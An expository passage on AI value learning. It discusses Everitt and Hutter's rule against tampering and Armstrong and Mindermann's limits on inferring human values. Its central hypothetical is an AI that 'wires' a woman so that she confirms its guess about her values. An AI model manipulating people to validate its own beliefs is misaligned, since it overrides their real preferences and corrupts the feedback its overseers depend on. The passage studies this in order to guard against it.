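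Everitt and Hutter were thinking of agents that tamper with their own sensors, but a similar rule could apply to an AI that alters people. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that a woman values bliss above everything else. If it asks her and she answers truthfully, its confidence has a 30% chance of rising to 100% and a 70% chance of falling to 0%, so on average it stays at 30%. If it wires her before asking, she will almost certainly say yes. The AI can foresee that this will raise its confidence, so the rule forbids wiring her.

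Everitt and Hutter's proof that the rule works covers only agents that take a single action. The designers also have to supply reasonable starting beliefs about what people might want. Everitt and Hutter left open how to do that reliably, which again raises the need for the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say no amount of observation can provide.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their account has no natural default against which to measure interference, so an AI that fails to help someone can serve her values as badly as one that meddles. For example, an AI that withheld a safe treatment for chronic pain until it was certain that comfort mattered would already be acting on a guess about what people value.
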